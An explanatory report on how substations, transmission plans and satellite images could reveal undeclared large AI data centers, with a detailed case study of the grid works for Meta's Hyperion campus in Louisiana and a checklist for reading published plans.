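# Substations and Transmission Lines as Evidence of Large Undeclared Data Centers

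## Why a large data center leaves works on the electricity grid

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers that run around the clock. The largest ones built for artificial intelligence draw as much electricity as a city, which is more than ordinary street wires can carry. They need transformers, a substation and often a high-voltage line. Most of this equipment stands outdoors. It takes years to plan and build, and many grid operators publish the plans. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a country's computing capacity from its grid, even if the owners of the computers don't disclose it.

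Grid works could help check compliance with an international agreement under which states limit AI computing and report every facility above a certain size. If a state builds such a facility without reporting it, making it an undeclared data center, inspections of the reported sites will not reveal it. A verifier, whoever checks compliance, needs evidence that does not depend on the state's honesty. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses two terms from arms control to separate the verifier's tasks. Correctness means that the known chips are doing what the declaration says they do. Completeness means that the accounts include every chip that could train a model. Grid works help check completeness because a substation can lead a verifier to an unlisted site, but they do not indicate what the chips there compute.

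The value of such evidence depends on how well grid works indicate a site's demand for electricity and on how easily a state can hide the works or do without them.

### From the power plant to the server

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and it is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A typical American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts on average, according to Parshall, so 1 MW supplies roughly 800 homes.

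Voltage, measured here in kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts), is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Power depends on voltage times current, so a line at higher voltage can carry the same power with less current. Current heats the wire, and the heat grows with the square of the current. Carrying 100 MW on an ordinary three-wire circuit takes about 4,600 amperes at 12.47 kV, a common voltage for American neighborhood lines. At 138 kV it takes about 420 amperes, and the same wire loses roughly 120 times less energy as heat. This is why large amounts of power travel at high voltage, and why a big customer cannot simply be connected to the nearest pole with a thicker cable.

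A transformer changes one voltage into another. It is rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt (MW). In an alternating-current system, current and voltage can fall slightly out of step, and then part of the current heats the equipment without delivering useful power. The MVA figure counts all of the current. The gap between MVA and MW is usually small because utilities require customers to limit it. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2026) reports that Ameren, a utility in Missouri and Illinois, makes customers correct the mismatch once useful power drops below 95 percent of the MVA. Under that rule, a fully loaded 100 MVA transformer delivers at least 95 MW.

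Power leaves a plant on transmission lines, which in the United States run at 115 to 765 kV and carry from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt. Each line needs a right-of-way, a strip of land that the owner keeps clear. Lines meet at switchyards and substations. A switchyard routes high-voltage power without changing its voltage, so it has no main transformers. A substation has transformers as well as switches. At both, the circuits join at busbars, heavy metal conductors that serve as a common junction, and circuit breakers can cut off any line that develops a fault.

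From there the voltage comes down in stages. In Parshall's outline of the American grid, transmission substations reduce it to between 34.5 and 138 kV, and distribution substations, each handling some 10 to 100 MW, reduce it again to between 4 and 35 kV. Medium-voltage lines called feeders then run to neighborhoods. The median feeder carries 6.5 MVA at its peak. Finally, small transformers on poles or concrete pads reduce the voltage to the few hundred volts or less that buildings use.

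A large data center handles the lower half of this chain itself. The high-voltage line ends at a substation on or beside the site, and the site's own medium-voltage feeders, often underground, run from there to each building. Smaller transformers near the walls lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. The power then passes through battery systems that cover short interruptions and reaches the data hall, the room that holds the servers.

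Planners add spare equipment at the upper stages. Their usual rule, N-1, requires supply to continue after any one line or transformer fails. The firm capacity of a substation or group of lines is what it can still deliver after losing its largest single element. For example, three 50 MVA transformers have a total capacity of 150 MVA but a firm capacity of 100 MVA. An observer who adds up the capacity of all the equipment in the yard will therefore tend to overestimate the load.

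### How the size of a load decides its connection

*A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of data center sizes from 5 MW, on the distribution network, to 500 MW or more. A 5 MW data center fits on a single median feeder if the feeder has room. The utility may need to do little more than extend a cable and install some pad-mounted transformers, as it would for a hospital or a shopping center.

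A 50 MW load would fill about eight median feeders and could take up most of a distribution substation that the utility built for other customers nearby. The obvious way to supply it is through a dedicated substation on a higher-voltage line. A large load is a single electricity customer big enough to need its own grid works, which starts at roughly 10 MW.

No sharp size cutoff separates data centers that connect to the distribution network from those that connect to the transmission system. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an American nonprofit for grid engineers, gives overlapping bands: typically under 10 MW for distribution, about 10 to 30 MW for the intermediate network called sub-transmission, and usually 20 MW or more for transmission. ESIG gives the voltages dividing these bands only as examples. RMI, an energy research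 nonprofit, puts everything above about 20 MW on the transmission system. ESIG finds that most loads of 10 to 30 MW get a dedicated circuit at one of the two lower levels. A 25 MW data center could therefore connect to the transmission system or to a lower-voltage network, depending on which lines run nearby.

Grid operators also define "large" differently. Powell and colleagues report that the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, counts a customer as large from 10 MW if it connects at 69 kV or below, and from 50 MW if it connects at a higher voltage. Texas applies its reporting law from 75 MW. These thresholds mark the size at which a customer begins to concern the operator, but a much smaller customer can already need visible equipment.

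China's official supply rules, the *供电营业规则*, similarly list standard high-voltage supplies of 10, 35, 110 and 220 kV, with some regional variants. They require a customer who needs 110 kV or above to design the receiving installation as a terminal substation, meaning one at the end of a line. Customers at these voltages who follow the published rules therefore need a substation for legal as well as engineering reasons.

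| Size of load | Typical connection | Typical works | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 10 MW | Distribution, 4–34.5 kV | Existing or extended feeder; small transformers beside the building | ESIG; Parshall |
| About 10–30 MW | Sub-transmission, 34.5–69 kV, or a dedicated distribution circuit | Dedicated circuit; a small substation if supply arrives at the higher voltage | ESIG |
| From 20–30 MW to the low hundreds | Transmission, 69 kV and up | Dedicated substation with large transformers; a short line or a link to a nearby substation | ESIG; RMI; Zahedi and colleagues |
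| Several hundred MW and up | High-voltage transmission, within 115–765 kV | One or more substations, often a switchyard; new or reinforced lines | Matevosyan and Mai; Parshall |

Some utilities require more equipment than the cheapest connection would need. The cheapest way to join a transmission line is a tap, a T-junction partway along it. Pacific Gas and Electric, in California, does not permit new taps on lines of 100 kV or more, according to Zahedi and colleagues, so a customer connecting at those voltages has to do so at a substation. Ameren requires at least a ring bus, a loop of busbars with breakers between the circuits, so that crews can isolate one section while the others keep working.

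A new substation is rarely enough for a load in the last row of the table. Matevosyan and Mai (2026) note in *Grid Integration of Large Loads* that, in many regions, a single new facility can match or exceed the rating of a transmission line or the output of the largest generating unit. If nearby lines can carry 400 MW each, two of them could supply a 600 MW campus on a normal day. If one failed, the campus would be 200 MW short, so meeting N-1 would take a third line or stronger ones. The extra power also has to reach the area, which can require upgrades far from the site. Loads of this size used to be rare. Matevosyan and Mai name one earlier exception, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky that drew more than 3,000 MW at its peak.

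New transmission often takes more than ten years, according to Matevosyan and Mai, while the data center itself takes two or three. Some owners get around the wait with what ESIG describes as a bridging connection, in which the site starts up on local feeders or sub-transmission and moves to a permanent transmission supply later. The early grid works at such a site can look far too small for its eventual size. Other owners build on-site generation, meaning their own power plant on the customer's side of the utility meter. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research organization compiles its public database of AI data centers, says that even these sites will almost always connect to the grid at some point, and so will need a substation nearby. That judgment is about companies that want cheap and reliable power, and a government that cares more about secrecy might choose differently.

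### Megawatts and chips

An agreement on AI would probably count chips or computing capacity, while grid works can only indicate megawatts. Converting between them requires three quantities.

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling, lighting and other overheads. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for others. The more familiar PUE is based on average energy use over a period. The peak version matters more here because the grid connection must supply enough power on the hottest afternoon of the year.

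The third term, the H100-equivalent, is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI compares chips by their maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic, which for the H100 is about 1.98 quadrillion operations per second. A newer chip can count as several H100-equivalents.

Large sites in late 2026 need roughly 10 MW of IT power per 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's database. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has an estimated 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or 8.5 MW per 10,000. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 818,000 on 1,037 MW, or 12.7 MW per 10,000. Actual H100s use more power. Parshall puts 20,000 of them at 32 MW including cooling, or 16 MW per 10,000. The figure will keep falling as chips improve, but it will be higher for a state that has to rely on less efficient ones.

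The same arithmetic gives a rough minimum size for data centers that this kind of evidence can reveal. A site drawing 10 MW in total, with a peak PUE of 1.3, has 7.7 MW for its computers, enough for perhaps 6,000 to 9,000 H100-equivalents. A smaller data center may need no grid works of its own. That minimum is far above 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 H100s draws 26 kilowatts, about as much as twenty homes.

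The largest data centers need very large grid connections. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle and Colossus 2 at the top, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW of IT power. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. With a peak PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle would need a supply of around 1,240 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The data center figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

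Sites outside the United States tend to be smaller, but many are still large loads. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia has 473 MW. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is still about 78,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw close to 80 MW before cooling, using the round number above, and probably more given the chips Huawei has to use.

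Epoch AI's database covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the database mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024 and American sites below about 100 MW. Even so, a dedicated team using satellite images, permits and company announcements may be missing half of the total, although most of the owners were presumably not trying to hide their sites.

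## Reading transmission plans for signs of a new large load

A transmission plan is a grid operator's published list of the lines and substations it expects to need, with its reasons. A verifier can use one to learn of grid projects years before there is anything to photograph. But a plan may contain hundreds of projects, most of them unrelated to data centers, and utilities often describe the relevant ones in very general terms.

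### From load forecast to construction

Planning starts with a load forecast, an estimate of the peak demand at each substation in future years. Ordinary demand changes slowly, with population and local business. A data center adds tens or hundreds of megawatts of demand at a single point, and planners call this added demand a block load. They usually learn of it when the customer asks for a connection, often under a code name.

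The planner enters the forecast into a power-flow model, a computer model of the region's major lines, transformers, power plants and loads. For a given pattern of generation and demand, the model calculates the voltage at each substation and the flow on each line. The flow on a high-voltage line is approximately

P = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin δ

Here V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends of the line, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current, which grows with length), and δ is the angle by which the voltage at one end lags the voltage at the other. Power divides among all available paths according to this relation, whatever route the utility might prefer. A new load in one county can therefore overload a line in another, so some of the grid upgrades for a data center are far from it.

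The planner then runs the N-1 test, which removes one line or transformer from the model, recalculates the flows, and restores it before removing the next. Suppose that three identical lines, each able to carry 400 MW, supply an area with a peak demand of 500 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 250 MW each. A new 400 MW customer raises the peak to 900 MW. With all three lines working, each carries 300 MW, which is within its limit. If one fails, the other two would have to carry 450 MW each, 12.5 percent above their limit. The planner records the overload and compares remedies, such as higher-capacity wires or a fourth line. With a fourth line, losing one leaves three that carry 300 MW each.

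Very large loads also call for a transient stability study, which simulates the seconds after a fault to see whether generators and voltages recover. Miller (2026), a power engineer who testified before Louisiana's utility regulator, warns that a project of several gigawatts raises the chance that an untested operating condition will strain the grid. Because of such studies, planners may add equipment that a simple comparison of megawatts would not explain.

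The chosen remedy then needs approval, often twice. In the central United States, utilities submit projects to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinates the grid from the Canadian border to Louisiana. MISO's 2025 plan had 432 projects costing almost $12.3 billion, according to RTO Insider's *MTEP 25*. A utility that can't wait for the annual plan can ask for an expedited review. Before the 2025 plan was final, MISO was already reviewing 43 such requests, meant to support almost 14 GW of new load, or an average of about 320 MW each. The expedited list is therefore a good place to start looking for a large new load. After MISO approves a line, a state regulator may have to certify it. The utility then acquires the land and builds it.

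### Which entries suggest a large load

The most useful entries describe a new delivery point, where a utility hands power over to a customer. MISO (2025) lists a 345 kV substation called New Truett, classified as load growth, which will connect a 1,000 MW load at Pontoon Beach, Illinois. It will have room for eight circuit or transformer positions, cost $102.2 million and enter service in December 2028. The entry doesn't give the customer's name or business, but a verifier would know the town, the size of the load and the planned service date three years ahead.

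Neighboring grid operators can be a second source for the same information. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, republished MISO's project entries in a document about their shared border and marked those that had gone through expedited review (PJM, 2026). A state that removed an entry from its own plan might not be able to remove it from its neighbor's.

Many entries don't give the new load in megawatts, but a transformer addition can still be suspicious if the local population isn't growing. A 100 MVA transformer can supply about 79,000 American households at their average consumption, or about 26,000 if they draw three times that at the peak. A county that gets such a transformer without adding close to that many households probably has a new industrial customer, unless the transformer is a spare or supports electric heating and vehicles.

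A line that ends at an industrial plot also suggests a large customer, but the plan alone may not show whether that customer is a data center or a steel mill. Entergy, a utility group in the southern United States, is spending $498 million on grid work for two customers at an industrial park in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. The Hayride's *Entergy commits $500M for new industrial loads in Ascension Parish* reports that Entergy would not identify the customers, but a regulator mentioned Hyundai Steel when discussing the approval.

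The link between a new substation and a new customer can also be indirect. At Grenada, Mississippi, Entergy signed up a block load in 2023 that used all the remaining capacity of the feeders and transformers serving an industrial park. It then built a 115 kV substation for $37.3 million, finishing in summer 2025. According to Entergy's *Mississippi transmission projects*, the new substation is for growth beyond that first customer. A reader could correctly infer a large new load from this entry, but would be wrong to take the substation's capacity as that customer's demand.

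Replacements of old equipment are not usually evidence of new demand, and neither are connections for wind and solar farms, whose substations raise the voltage to send power out. These entries are still worth checking before discarding them, because a replacement may have a much higher rating than the original, and a power plant may be connecting at the same place as a large customer.

### The works for Meta's Hyperion campus

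Hyperion is a data center campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, northeast Louisiana. Its grid projects are unusually well documented because Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, had to ask the state's Public Service Commission to approve part of the power supply. Entergy applied on October 30, 2024, about nine months after Meta first approached it. The commission voted four to one to approve a settlement on August 20, 2025, as S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports.

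Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) describes a new substation, Smalling, where transformers will reduce the voltage from 500 kV to 230 kV. Entergy is cutting the existing 500 kV line between Baxter Wilson and Perryville and bringing both ends into Smalling. Two more 500 kV lines will connect Smalling to a new switchyard, Car Gas Road, about a mile from the Perryville substation, giving Smalling four 500 kV connections in total. Eight 230 kV lines will run from Smalling to six substations on Meta's land. The motion also describes a separate 500 kV line farther west, which will join the Mount Olive and Sarepta stations, and a 1,200 MVA transformer at Sarepta.

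In March 2026 Entergy applied to supply a second Meta development next to the first. Burgess (2026), a consultant who testified for two nonprofits in that case, lists the additional lines and their target dates. The table combines this information with the settlement filing and two of Entergy Louisiana's public project pages, *Select transmission projects* and *NELA Transmission Lines 500kV*.

| Works | Voltage and length | Cost | Completion or status | Who pays first |
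|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smalling, six site substations and eight lines to them | 500/230 kV | No separate figure | Approved or exempt in 2025 | Meta |
| Car Gas Road and two lines to Smalling | 500 kV, 25–30 miles each | $500 million | End of 2027 | Meta |
| Mount Olive–Sarepta line | 500 kV, about 60 miles | $358–546 million | Under construction | All customers |
| Expansion: local lines and nine switching stations | 230 kV, 20–30 miles | No public figure | August 2030 | Meta |
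| Expansion: Smalling–El Dorado line | 500 kV, about 90 miles | No public figure | December 2030 | Meta |
| Expansion: West Fork Creek–Boeuf line and a switching station | 500 kV, about 150 miles | $1.46 billion | December 2031 | Entergy |

*Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that work on the Mount Olive–Sarepta line was underway by September 2026. The expansion is less certain because commissioners are due to vote on it on December 16, 2026, and *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote.

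The Mount Olive–Sarepta line was the only part of the original grid works that needed the commission's certification. Louisiana's rules exempt the substations, the lines into the site and the temporary supply for construction. Entergy listed them anyway so that the commission would confirm the exemptions. Someone who searched only for certified lines would have found this one, which runs between Lincoln and Webster parishes, and would have started looking for the data center well west of its site in Richland Parish.

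Entergy's explanation of the Mount Olive–Sarepta line would not have helped much either. On its public project list, Entergy justifies the line by citing reliability and the region's "unprecedented economic growth", without mentioning Meta. It uses almost the same words for several lines in south Louisiana. In the regulatory case, Entergy argued that the line was necessary to meet national reliability standards and would benefit everyone. Glick (2025), testifying for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, answered that Entergy had not shown that anyone except the data center needed the line immediately.

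Money was at stake in this disagreement because a line that serves the whole system can be charged to all customers, while Meta pays for works that serve only Meta. Utilities therefore have a reason to emphasize a line's general benefits, even if one customer determines when they build it. Who pays is often better evidence of a project's purpose than the stated reason, but it is imperfect, since all customers are paying for the Mount Olive–Sarepta line.

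Small upgrades can also be easy to overlook. Entergy's filing includes a $750,000 job to install new equipment at the Sterlington substation so that it can carry at least 3,000 amperes. The job would look like routine maintenance in a long list of projects.

Other details in public lists can be misleading. Entergy's March 2026 list marks the West Fork Creek–Boeuf line as "in progress", although the utility had applied for approval only that month. The testimony calls the Boeuf end St. Landry, so a reader could count one line twice. The published costs of Mount Olive–Sarepta differ by nearly $190 million, perhaps because the estimates cover different equipment or were made at different times. It is safer to match entries by endpoints and voltage than by names or costs.

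### Working back to the location and size

A large load's location is easier to find than its size. A reader can find it by mapping the new circuits and seeing where they end. In the Hyperion filing, the 500 kV lines meet at Smalling, and eight lower-voltage lines continue to six substations on one customer's land. No line continues to a town or another utility. Even without Meta's name, this layout would indicate a single very large customer at that site.

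The three-line example from earlier can be worked in reverse to estimate the size of a new load. Before the new customer arrived, the lines had a firm capacity of 800 MW and a peak demand of 500 MW, leaving room for another 300 MW. The operator then announced a fourth line. If one customer prompted this, that customer should need more than 300 MW, since otherwise the existing lines would have been enough. The fourth line raises firm capacity to 1,200 MW, which leaves room for at most 700 MW. The customer's actual load was 400 MW. The estimated range is wide, and calculating it requires the rating of every line and the existing peak demand, which outsiders often don't have. The upper limit also assumes that no further reinforcement will follow.

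Entergy's filings let a reader estimate the minimum size of a load even though the utility withheld the figure. The public version of Glick's testimony omits Meta's demand but mentions a shortfall between that demand and the capacity of the three gas-fired units Entergy proposed. Those units total 2,262 MW, so the demand must be higher. S&P Global reports that MISO's information on one of the plants put the need it would meet at more than 2.00–2.25 GW. Both sources indicate a demand of at least about 2.2 GW, and neither gives an upper limit.

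The capacity of new power plants is a poor substitute for the missing figure, however. In the first phase the new plants fell short of the load, but with the expansion they would probably exceed it. The seven proposed units would bring the gas plants to a total of about 7.5 GW. Miller cites Meta's announcement that the campus will reach 5 GW of "compute capacity". If that means IT power, a peak PUE of 1.2 gives a total demand of 6 GW, which the plants would exceed by a quarter. Utilities need reserves for breakdowns and maintenance, and Entergy also plans to use these plants for its other customers.

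Dates can help group the works. Burgess gives August 2030 for the expansion's local lines and December 2030 for the line to El Dorado, and Meta's demand should reach its full contracted level in September 2031. Works that meet at one place and finish just before a steep increase in demand probably have a common cause. The West Fork Creek–Boeuf line comes three months after that increase, so dates alone would not have been enough to group it with the others.

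### Regional lines and uncertain forecasts

Inferring a new large load from a transmission plan is much harder when the line serves a whole region. Entergy's Texas subsidiary is building a 145-mile, 500 kV line in southeast Texas, which is part of MISO's grid. The $1.4 billion project spans eight counties and adds two substations, according to Energy Central. Its stated purpose is to reinforce the region's supply. The Public Utility Commission of Texas issued its original order on October 7, 2025, and received requests to reconsider it in November, according to its *Order on Rehearing*. Approval of a 41-mile companion line, which Entergy also attributes to regional growth, completed the major approvals in the company's plan for the area.

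A 500 kV line of that length could supply a gigawatt-scale data center, but it could just as well supply a mix of refineries, chemical plants and growing towns. A verifier would learn more from the substations where local lines branch off than from the line itself. A verifier who flagged every regional 500 kV project would spend most of the inspection budget on ordinary growth in demand.

European plans often make the problem worse because so much new transmission there is built to move renewable power. The Ten-Year Network Development Plan, from the association of European transmission operators, concentrates on projects that matter across borders and does not assign them to individual customers. Germany's national plan includes SuedLink, a 525 kV direct-current connection about 700 kilometers long that will carry up to 4 GW. Construction began in 2023, and the project costs roughly €10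 billion. Its main purpose is to bring wind power from the north to the south, so its size is not evidence of a new load at the southern end. Germany's regional and local plans are more useful for finding one because they show transformer additions and customer connections.

Forecasts can also overstate new load. A developer may ask several utilities for power for the same data center and build only where power is available first. If every utility includes the request in its forecast, one project appears as several. Some requested projects are never built. An announced gigawatt of load should therefore count only as a lead until there is a signed contract, a customer payment or work at the site.

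Plans also change after construction starts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have taken its site in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2.1 GW. Microsoft then partnered with the developer on an adjacent 900 MW site. A verifier relying on the original plan would have estimated the additional power correctly but attributed it to OpenAI instead of Microsoft.

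Projected demand can also rise. Meta raised its projection while Entergy's first application was pending, and Entergy added grid works to match. Entergy filed its second application seven months after the first was approved. A single edition of a plan can understate a site's eventual size by gigawatts, so the differences between editions deserve as much attention as the latest edition.

The absence of a project is also weak evidence, because a new data center may take over an existing connection. Epoch AI expects the Stargate site at Lordstown, Ohio, to draw up to 0.3 GW and probably to use a substation that already serves the factory there. Such a load might appear in a plan only as a small upgrade, or not at all.

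### What security rules and trade secrecy withhold

The data that would make these calculations precise could also help someone attack the grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission protects Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information. This includes specific engineering and design details useful for planning an attack, such as detailed power-flow models and the results of tests that show which failures would do the most damage. People who want the files must identify themselves, explain why they need them and usually sign a nondisclosure agreement. A foreign verifier could not count on access unless a verification agreement provided for it.

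The rule does not cover information that only gives the general location of infrastructure, so project names, endpoints, voltages, costs and completion dates usually stay public. Public documents omit the rating of each line, the existing load at each substation and the exact failure that justified the project, which are needed for the reverse calculation. Operators also keep some entire studies private. RTO Insider mentions a nonpublic MISO study of extreme events from the 2025 planning cycle.

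Trade secrecy is a separate obstacle, and it mattered more in the Hyperion case. Entergy published the route and voltage of its lines but withheld Meta's demand as commercially sensitive. *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026) reports that an independent judge recommended allowing subpoenas for information on jobs and power demand, but the commission rejected the recommendation by three votes to one. The newspaper notice for the expansion, in the Madison Journal, referred only to a new customer with a proposed facility in northeast Louisiana.

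A utility's need for land is harder to keep secret because the utility has to deal with the owners. *Entergy says Meta power lines serve 'public purpose'* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Entergy asked a court to make landowners in Lincoln Parish give up property rights for lines serving Meta's data center. *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that other landowners have sued the commission for speeding up the approvals. Court files and local newspapers can therefore show which customer a line serves when the transmission plan does not. This works much less well in a country where the state can take land without a public case.

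### A checklist for a published plan

A reader with a plan in hand could go through it in this order:

1. Put aside like-for-like replacements and connections for wind, solar and batteries. Keep any replacement that substantially raises a rating.
2. Look first at expedited projects and entries with words such as "block load", "delivery point" or "customer-funded".
3. Map the endpoints and find where the new circuits stop. Include substations and short lines that need no formal approval, since these are often closest to the customer.
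4. Compare the added capacity with growth in known industry and in homes, counting homes at their peak demand.
5. Find out who pays. If one customer pays for everything at a site, the works are probably for that customer.
6. Search for related power plants, temporary construction supplies, land disputes and newspaper notices within a year or two of the same dates.
7. Compare the entry with earlier and later editions, and with neighboring operators' plans. Match projects by endpoints and voltage so that a change of name does not create a second project.
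8. Write down a minimum and maximum load, with the assumptions behind each. If line ratings or existing demand are missing, leave the range wide.
9. List the other customers that could explain the works, then check the site in satellite images.

A positive result from this list is a reason to investigate a site. The evidence is stronger if several kinds of record agree, especially if they come from different organizations. Newspaper articles based on the same utility filing count as one source.

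If a state publishes no transmission plan, the verifier loses the years of warning, the stated reasons for new substations, and a way to rule out innocent projects. Where a plan exists, most new substations have an entry that someone can check, and one built without an entry stands out. A government hiding a data center could leave its substation out of the plan or describe it as a supply for a new suburb, but an observer can still compare the plan with the site. Without a plan, equipment tenders, environmental assessments and notices to landowners may fill some of the gap, but a state that controls the grid company can withhold those too. The search then has to begin with satellite images of the whole country.

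## Finding substations and power lines in satellite images

To find substations and power lines, analysts choose a search area and scan free satellite images of it for freshly cleared land. They then buy sharper images of the promising sites, identify the equipment, trace each power line to both ends, and use older images to date the construction. A large outdoor substation is fairly easy to recognize in a sharp image, but deciding which sites to buy images of is much harder, because a country may have thousands of substations and nearly all of them serve ordinary customers.

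### Choosing where to search

A data center that takes power from the grid must connect to an existing line or to a station on one, even if the nearest line is 50 kilometers away. A verifier can therefore search along the existing high-voltage network and follow any new line that branches off. Suppose a country of 500,000 square kilometers, about the size of Spain, has 40,000 kilometers of high-voltage line. A strip reaching one kilometer to either side of every line covers at most 80,000 square kilometers, or 16 percent of the country. This search could miss a site that generates all its own power.

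The strip should follow the smaller high-voltage lines as well as the largest ones. *SPARC* (2026), which links European internet facilities to the grid, notes that most open grid models start at 220 kV, so they leave out the 110–220 kV network, which is the nearest high-voltage source for most facilities.

The verifier needs a map of the existing grid to draw the strip. The obvious choice is OpenStreetMap, a free world map whose volunteer editors trace power lines and substations from aerial images. Open Infrastructure Map, a website that displays this data, shows about 7.0 million kilometers of power lines. MapYourGrid, a project that organizes the volunteers, estimates that OpenStreetMap covers 76 percent of the world's grid, or 85 percent excluding China. If China has a quarter of the world's grid, these estimates imply that OpenStreetMap covers only about half of China's grid.

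Coverage also tends to be worse at lower voltages. *The GIST Korea Test System* (2026) found that OpenStreetMap had 100 percent of the published length of South Korean lines at 765 kV, 96 percent at 345 kV and 79 percent at 154 kV. The map showed no line reaching 130 substations at the 154 kV level. In Europe, *Modelling the High-Voltage Grid Using Open Data for Europe and Beyond* (2024) found that the mapped transmission grid agreed with the official inventory of the transmission operators' association, although Sweden had larger discrepancies.

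A substation missing from OpenStreetMap is therefore a reasonable lead in much of Europe but a poor one in China. The date a line appears on the map also isn't good evidence of when it was built. The mapped length of lines grew by 5.6 percent in 2025, and much of that growth probably came from volunteers adding older lines.

The map also lacks many electrical details. Voltage is missing for 15.6 percent of the line length in Open Infrastructure Map, about 8 percent of lines by MapYourGrid's count, and 15 to 30 percent of American lines according to *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026). These figures probably differ because they count different sets of lines. The same paper notes that the map has no line ratings and often shows several parallel circuits as one line. *Open grid data has a huge public benefit*, a defense of publishing such maps, says that OpenStreetMap includes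 only visible, above-ground infrastructure. A verifier can use the map to decide where to look, but not to work out how much power a site can draw.

### What the images show and what they cost

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The best free source for a wide search is Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites with a resolution of 10 meters. Each satellite passes over a given place every 10 days. *Improving satellite imagery segmentation using multiple Sentinel-2 revisits* (Jindgar and Lindsay, 2024) gives an interval of 5 days for the satellites combined.

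A substation yard 200 meters across is 20 Sentinel-2 pixels wide, which is enough to show a pale rectangle but not the equipment in it. A new right-of-way through forest appears as a straight pale stripe a few pixels wide. In desert or farmland the builders may have nothing to clear, and then the line can be invisible at this resolution. *An Optimized Composite YOLO Model for Transmission Tower Detection* (2026) gives the usual width of a transmission tower as 8 to 15 meters, so a tower is about one pixel wide.

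*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, recommends a resolution of 50 centimeters or better for viewing equipment. It estimates that commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the provider, resolution and area. A single recent image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Buyers can choose an existing image from an archive or order a new one. Google Earth offers many sharp images for free, but users can't choose the date.

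| Pixel size | Grid works an analyst can see | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Cleared land, large yards and buildings, rights-of-way through forest | Free from Sentinel-2, about every 5 days if the sky is clear |
| 50–60 cm | Gantries, main busbars, large transformers, towers and their shadows | Commercial archives and new orders; some free images in Google Earth |
| 30 cm or better | Radiators, individual breakers, shadows of long insulators | Mostly commercial; free coverage is best in cities |

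The search starts with free, blurry images because sharp ones are expensive. At $15 per square kilometer, one sharp picture of the whole 500,000-square-kilometer country would cost $7.5 million, and one of just the strip along its power lines would cost $1.2 million. If the free images narrowed the search to 200 places of 25 square kilometers each, sharp pictures of them would cost $75,000, although up-to-date images at the best resolution would cost several times as much.

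Epoch AI used this approach in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon was building data centers there. Its researchers scanned free images of the county, noticed a large area of newly cleared land, and zoomed in. The buildings matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. But the news report had told them which county to search, and the Federation doubts that analysts can find large data centers from scratch, because the buildings look too generic. Searching for grid construction helps with part of this problem, because analysts can follow a new right-of-way to a particular place, even if the building there could pass for a warehouse.

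Cloud is a common reason for a missed site. A satellite pass every five days gives 73 passes a year, but if cloud covers a region 80 percent of the time, only about 15 will be usable. The chance that cloud blocks all six passes in a month is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, and it is higher in a rainy season, when cloudy days come in runs. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, but the Federation leaves their use for tracking data centers to future research.

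Outdated images are harder to notice than cloudy ones because they look fine. Volunteer mappers in China have reported 500 kV lines, and at least one 500 kV substation, that do not appear in the images available to them. An analyst should check the date of every image before concluding that a site is empty. Free high-resolution imagery also tends to be poorest in rural areas, where many of the largest data centers are.

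### Identifying the equipment

From above, an outdoor substation looks like a flat gray lot, usually fenced, covered with thin metal structures and rows of boxes. Overhead lines arrive at gantries, tall steel frames that hold the wires at the edge of the lot. Power then flows to the busbars, which look like long parallel rods or wires across the lot. When the sun is low, the gantries and busbars cast a clear pattern of shadows that is often easier to see than the metal.

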